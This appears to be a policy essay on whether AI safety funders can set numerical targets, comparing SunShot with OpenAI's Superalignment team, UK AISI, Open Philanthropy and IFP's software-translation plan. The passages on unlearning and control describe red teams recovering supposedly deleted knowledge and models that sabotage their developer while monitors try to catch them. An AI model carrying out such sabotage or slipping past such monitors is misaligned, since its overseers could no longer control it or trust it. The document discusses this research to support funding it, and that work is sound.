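SunShot's numerical target was most useful for comparing ways to cut costs and for judging the whole program at the end. For other judgments, DOE relied on expert reviewers, as AI safety funders do. SunShot's results don't prove that expert review is good enough, since the program probably caused only a small part of the fall in solar prices.

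Having a numerical target did not protect the budget either. DOE still had cost targets for 2030 when it asked Congress for no solar research money in 2026 and 2027.

### AI safety as a whole and three smaller problems

AI safety as a whole has no such number, but some problems within it come closer to having one. The table applies the six questions from the earlier checklist to the field and to three of those problems.

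| Question | AI safety as a whole | Unlearning | Control | Safer old software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks what is wanted? | No known measure does | For some kinds of misuse | If the simulated attacker is strong enough | Partly, since attackers can switch methods |
| Outsiders can measure it? | Only parts of it | With access to the model | With access to the model | Yes |
| Agreed baseline? | No | Easy to measure | Different for each set of tasks | Yes |
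| Divides into parts? | Not reliably | By subject | By type of sabotage | By program |
| Plausible route? | Unknown | Not yet | For today's models | Yes |
| Users for the result? | Developers, if it pays or the law requires it | Developers | Developers | People who maintain software |

Unlearning means making a model forget something dangerous, such as how to alter a virus. Open Philanthropy would support a method only if researchers tested it against a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The red team gets the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and some of the deleted facts, and tries to recover the rest. The facts it gets must be unrelated to the ones it tries to recover, so that learning the first set doesn't reveal the second.

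Suppose a model answers 80% of multiple-choice questions about viruses correctly. After an unlearning method is applied, it scores 25%, the same as guessing. A red team then retrains it on half of the facts, and it scores 74% on questions about the other half. The model has recovered (74 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 89% of the lost knowledge, so the method mostly hid the facts instead of deleting them. A funder could set a target of less than 10% recovery. But Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that existing methods "utterly fail" at this, so the funder could only guess at a deadline.

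Control research assumes that a model may be trying to sabotage its developer. A blue team builds a system that uses the model for valuable work and watches for sabotage, while a red team makes the model attack. Researchers then measure the percentage of attacks that succeed and the percentage of the work that gets done. These measurements are only as reliable as the red team is skilled, and a future model may be a better attacker than any red team today.

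Nobody has a number for AI safety as a whole that would satisfy a funder if that number alone improved, which is the most important test for a numerical target. The probability of disaster would come closest, but nobody can measure it well enough.

### Superalignment: a deadline without a test

OpenAI tried something similar to SunShot in July 2023, when it created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said its goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", and it promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured as of July 2023. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

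The team had a deadline but no test for whether it had met the goal. The only numerical target was a share of computing power, which measured spending rather than results. That share applied only to OpenAI's computing power in 2023, so if the total had grown tenfold by 2027, the same amount would have been only 2% of it.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have met even this target. Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen unnamed sources who said the team never got the promised computing power. Quartz reported that company leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, about ten months into the four years, after Sutskever and Leike resigned.

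OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* describes a plan to train misaligned models on purpose and confirm that the team's techniques caught the worst kinds of misalignment. OpenAI could have turned this plan into an outcome target by promising to catch 90% of these models by 2027 and publishing its results each year. Outsiders would then have known how far the team had got when it closed. But this target wouldn't have made the company give the team computing power. For that, OpenAI would have had to let an outsider check how much the team received.

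### What grantmakers use instead

Most AI safety grantmakers don't claim to be near a solution, and they state their goals as questions. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the AISI-led Alignment Project fund asks how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. Schmidt Sciences wants researchers to forecast misalignment, find measurements and remedies that still work in new situations, and learn to oversee systems that are better than people at a task.

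These funders choose between proposals using written criteria and expert judgment. UK AISI's *How to apply* (2025) asks for research that is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, from a team that is likely to deliver. The first round drew more than 800 applications. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 60 won funding, or about one in 13 of all applications.

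AISI defines "innovative" research as research that goes beyond incremental improvements. Solar developers had no reason to care whether research was incremental. When a program has a cost target, even a dull project is demonstrably useful if it saves a few cents. Reviewers who have no such target may give novelty too much credit, because it is easier to see in a proposal than usefulness.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas, which it described as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It marked eight as favorites and said the bar would be high for three others, including "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence".

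Open Philanthropy then set out what a good proposal in each area should contain. A control proposal, for example, needed valuable tasks, a blue team's defenses and a strong red team. Standards like these help a reviewer compare two control projects, but they don't help the reviewer compare a control project with an unlearning project.

Funders also disagree about what is worth paying for. Open Philanthropy's favorites included searching for new jailbreaks. Schmidt Sciences excludes such work unless it is connected to the basic science of robustness, and it doesn't fund work on model safeguards under the same agenda. When the best route is uncertain, it helps if different funders back different approaches, as Foray and colleagues recommend for public programs in general, though the disagreement could also mean that nobody knows what matters.

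A fifth organization, the Institute for Progress (IFP), is a think tank that develops project plans and looks for people to fund and run them. *The Launch Sequence* (2025) is its collection of proposals for science and security. IFP requires applicants for the next edition to explain in 200 to 400 words why the market won't solve a problem fast enough and how a specific project would.

| Program | Goal | How it selects | When it stops | Results reported |
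|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence by mid-2027 | The team's own priorities, which OpenAI expected to change | After four years | Disbanded in 2024 |
| AISI's Alignment Project | Keep AI systems from taking, or attempting, dangerous actions | Five criteria and expert review | Each month's payment requires a progress report | More than 60 projects funded |
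| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Understand and reduce the risk of misaligned AI | 21 areas, with standards for each | No rule in the call | None in the call |
| Schmidt Sciences' 2026 agenda | Forecast, measure, correct and oversee | Fit with a list of open questions | No rule in the agenda | None in the agenda |
| IFP's Launch Sequence | Build what the market won't build in time | Evidence of a market failure and a concrete plan | Up to each project | Grants, legislation and a new federal science program |

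Funders write calls and agendas before they have any results, so the two entries of "none" are unsurprising. The lack of stopping rules is more serious, because a funder has to agree on those at the start.

AISI normally pays projects each month for work already done, and only if they submit reports on their milestones. This limits the loss if a team does nothing. But a team that reports honestly on a failing idea could keep getting paid, unless its contract says otherwise. AISI checks whether a project achieved its agreed outcomes only after the project ends and the money has been spent.

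### Many targets under one aim

A funder can set numerical targets for individual programs without setting one for the whole field. Agencies such as ARPA-E and DARPA, the US military's research agency, have aims too broad for a single number. Their managers run separate programs that last a few years, and each can have its own target. ARPA-E's program for solar power electronics, for instance, aimed to halve the cost of power conversion for utilities. Britain's Safeguarded AI has a similar structure but measures progress mainly without numbers.

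IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes a program of this kind for software security. Software written in older languages such as C and C++ can read or change parts of memory that it shouldn't touch. Attackers use these errors to crash the software or take it over, and AI makes the errors easier to find. They account for around 70% of the security flaws in such code. The newer language Rust prevents nearly all of them, but until recently, expensive experts had to translate code into Rust by hand.

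Under the plan, a new nonprofit would translate 100 million lines of widely used code before 2030 for about $100 million, or a dollar per line. Its staff would pick programs that many others depend on but few people maintain. AI would do the translation, automated tests would check that the new version behaves like the old one, and experts would review the result.

IFP expects savings of about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws at an average cost of $4.8 million, which comes to $24,000 per flaw, and that fixing a flaw costs another $3,000. At $27,000 per flaw, saving $2 billion would mean eliminating about 74,000 memory errors. If these make up 70% of all flaws, the code would need to contain about 106,000 flaws, or one for every 940 lines. If it had a tenth as many, the project would still save twice what it cost, provided people used the new code.

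That condition is the target's weak point. A manager who needs 100 million lines could translate big, easy programs that nobody wants to replace. If people switched to only 30 million of those lines, the cost would be $3.33 per line in use. Besides counting translations, IFP therefore wants to track adoption, effects on security and the health of the projects that maintain the code, but it sets no figures for these. A better target would require, for example, at least half of each program's users to switch within two years.

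IFP suggests tying government funding to milestones, which would give the program a stopping rule. The proposal hasn't yet become a program. In January 2026, IFP reported that Herbie Bradley, who wrote the proposal, had won grants to explore founding a nonprofit to do the work.

The Great Refactor shows that a problem made worse by AI can have a target much like SunShot's. The plan would make software harder to attack without changing how AI models behave, so it doesn't show that alignment can have such a target. Unlearning and control concern model behavior more directly, and a funder could write targets for both now. But nobody could write a sensible target for research on how to measure misalignment.

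Program-level targets also give a director no way to decide how to divide money between programs. If $10 million could either translate 10 million lines of code or lower the knowledge recovered after unlearning from 89% to 60%, the director has no formula for deciding which is better. SunShot didn't have this problem because a cent per watt was worth the same wherever DOE saved it.

Programs with numerical targets may also draw money away from research without them, since their managers can show progress more easily. A funder can prevent this by reserving part of its budget for research without targets, as DOE did when it set aside 15% for longer-term solar cells. An AI safety funder should probably reserve far more, because it knows far less than DOE did about which research will matter.

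A funder without a single number for AI safety can't run the whole field as one mission like SunShot. Within these limits, it can still run several smaller missions, each with its own numerical target, and judge the rest of the field by other means.

### Mistaking activity for progress

People who want more numbers have a good case against the results that funders report now. AISI announced that it had received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and raised £27 million, but those figures would be the same if every project failed. The grants date only from February 2026, so it is too early to expect findings. Still, a funder that hasn't said what it expects to find can call almost any set of papers a success.

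A test of progress matters more as budgets grow. IFP estimated that technical research against AI misuse and misalignment received roughly $100 million a year in 2025, and such work made up about 2% of AI papers. The OpenAI Foundation has since committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. If 1% of that went to safety research, the $250 million would equal two and a half years of funding at the 2025 rate. When funding grows faster than the supply of good ideas, a funder without such a test may just pay for more papers.

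The case against numerical targets for AI safety is that a wrong one could hide danger. OpenAI's own test of GPT-6 Astra showed no sign of the attacks that AISI saw in its simulations, so a funder whose target used OpenAI's test would have announced complete success. When a solar target is bad, the government wastes money, but people can see that electricity is still expensive. Developers relying on a bad safety target may give a dangerous model more freedom, and the first sign of the mistake could be an attack.

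The danger of false reassurance is a strong objection to using a number to declare AI safe, and no current measure is good enough for that purpose. The objection is weaker when a funder only has to decide which of two unlearning methods to support for another year. If the measure is wrong, the funder loses a year's grant, and without a measure it would have to guess anyway. A program can reduce the danger further by promising not to present its target as evidence that a model is safe to release.

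### Who would use a safety method

Even a good target doesn't ensure that anyone will use the resulting research. Utilities had a reason to buy cheaper solar power because they kept the savings. An AI developer that adopts a safety method pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to people outside the company who might otherwise have been harmed. If a monitor adds 10% to the cost of running a model, a competitor that doesn't use one can charge less.

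Companies will fund some safety methods because their customers want them. A business that lets an AI agent work on its files, for example, wants one that doesn't delete them, so developers have a commercial reason to make agents reliable. They have less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that their customers never think about. Even a company that has publicly called a problem urgent may prefer to use its chips for something else, as the Superalignment team discovered.

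Funders have tried to involve the likely users early. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business all support the Alignment Project, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Companies that help pay for research are more likely to read it. But these companies haven't promised to adopt the results, and their support could steer the fund toward methods they find convenient.

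The fund's future is also uncertain. In February 2026, AISI planned a second round for that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely. AISI does expect to offer other academic grants. A researcher who needs several years to turn an idea into something a company could use can't rely on one round of grants.

Governments can create demand directly. IFP wants federal agencies to favor memory-safe software when they buy, which would give companies a reason to switch. An agency buying AI agents could likewise require a monitor that has passed an independent control test. Legislators could require such a monitor for every powerful model, much as aviation regulators require safety features that passengers would not pay for separately.

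A research program can't pass such a law, but it can include adoption in its target. A program on monitoring might aim, by 2029, to catch 99% of a red team's attacks and to have the five largest developers running the monitor on all their internal agents. If it met only the first goal, the funder would know to spend its next grant on making the monitor cheaper or on helping a government write a rule requiring it.
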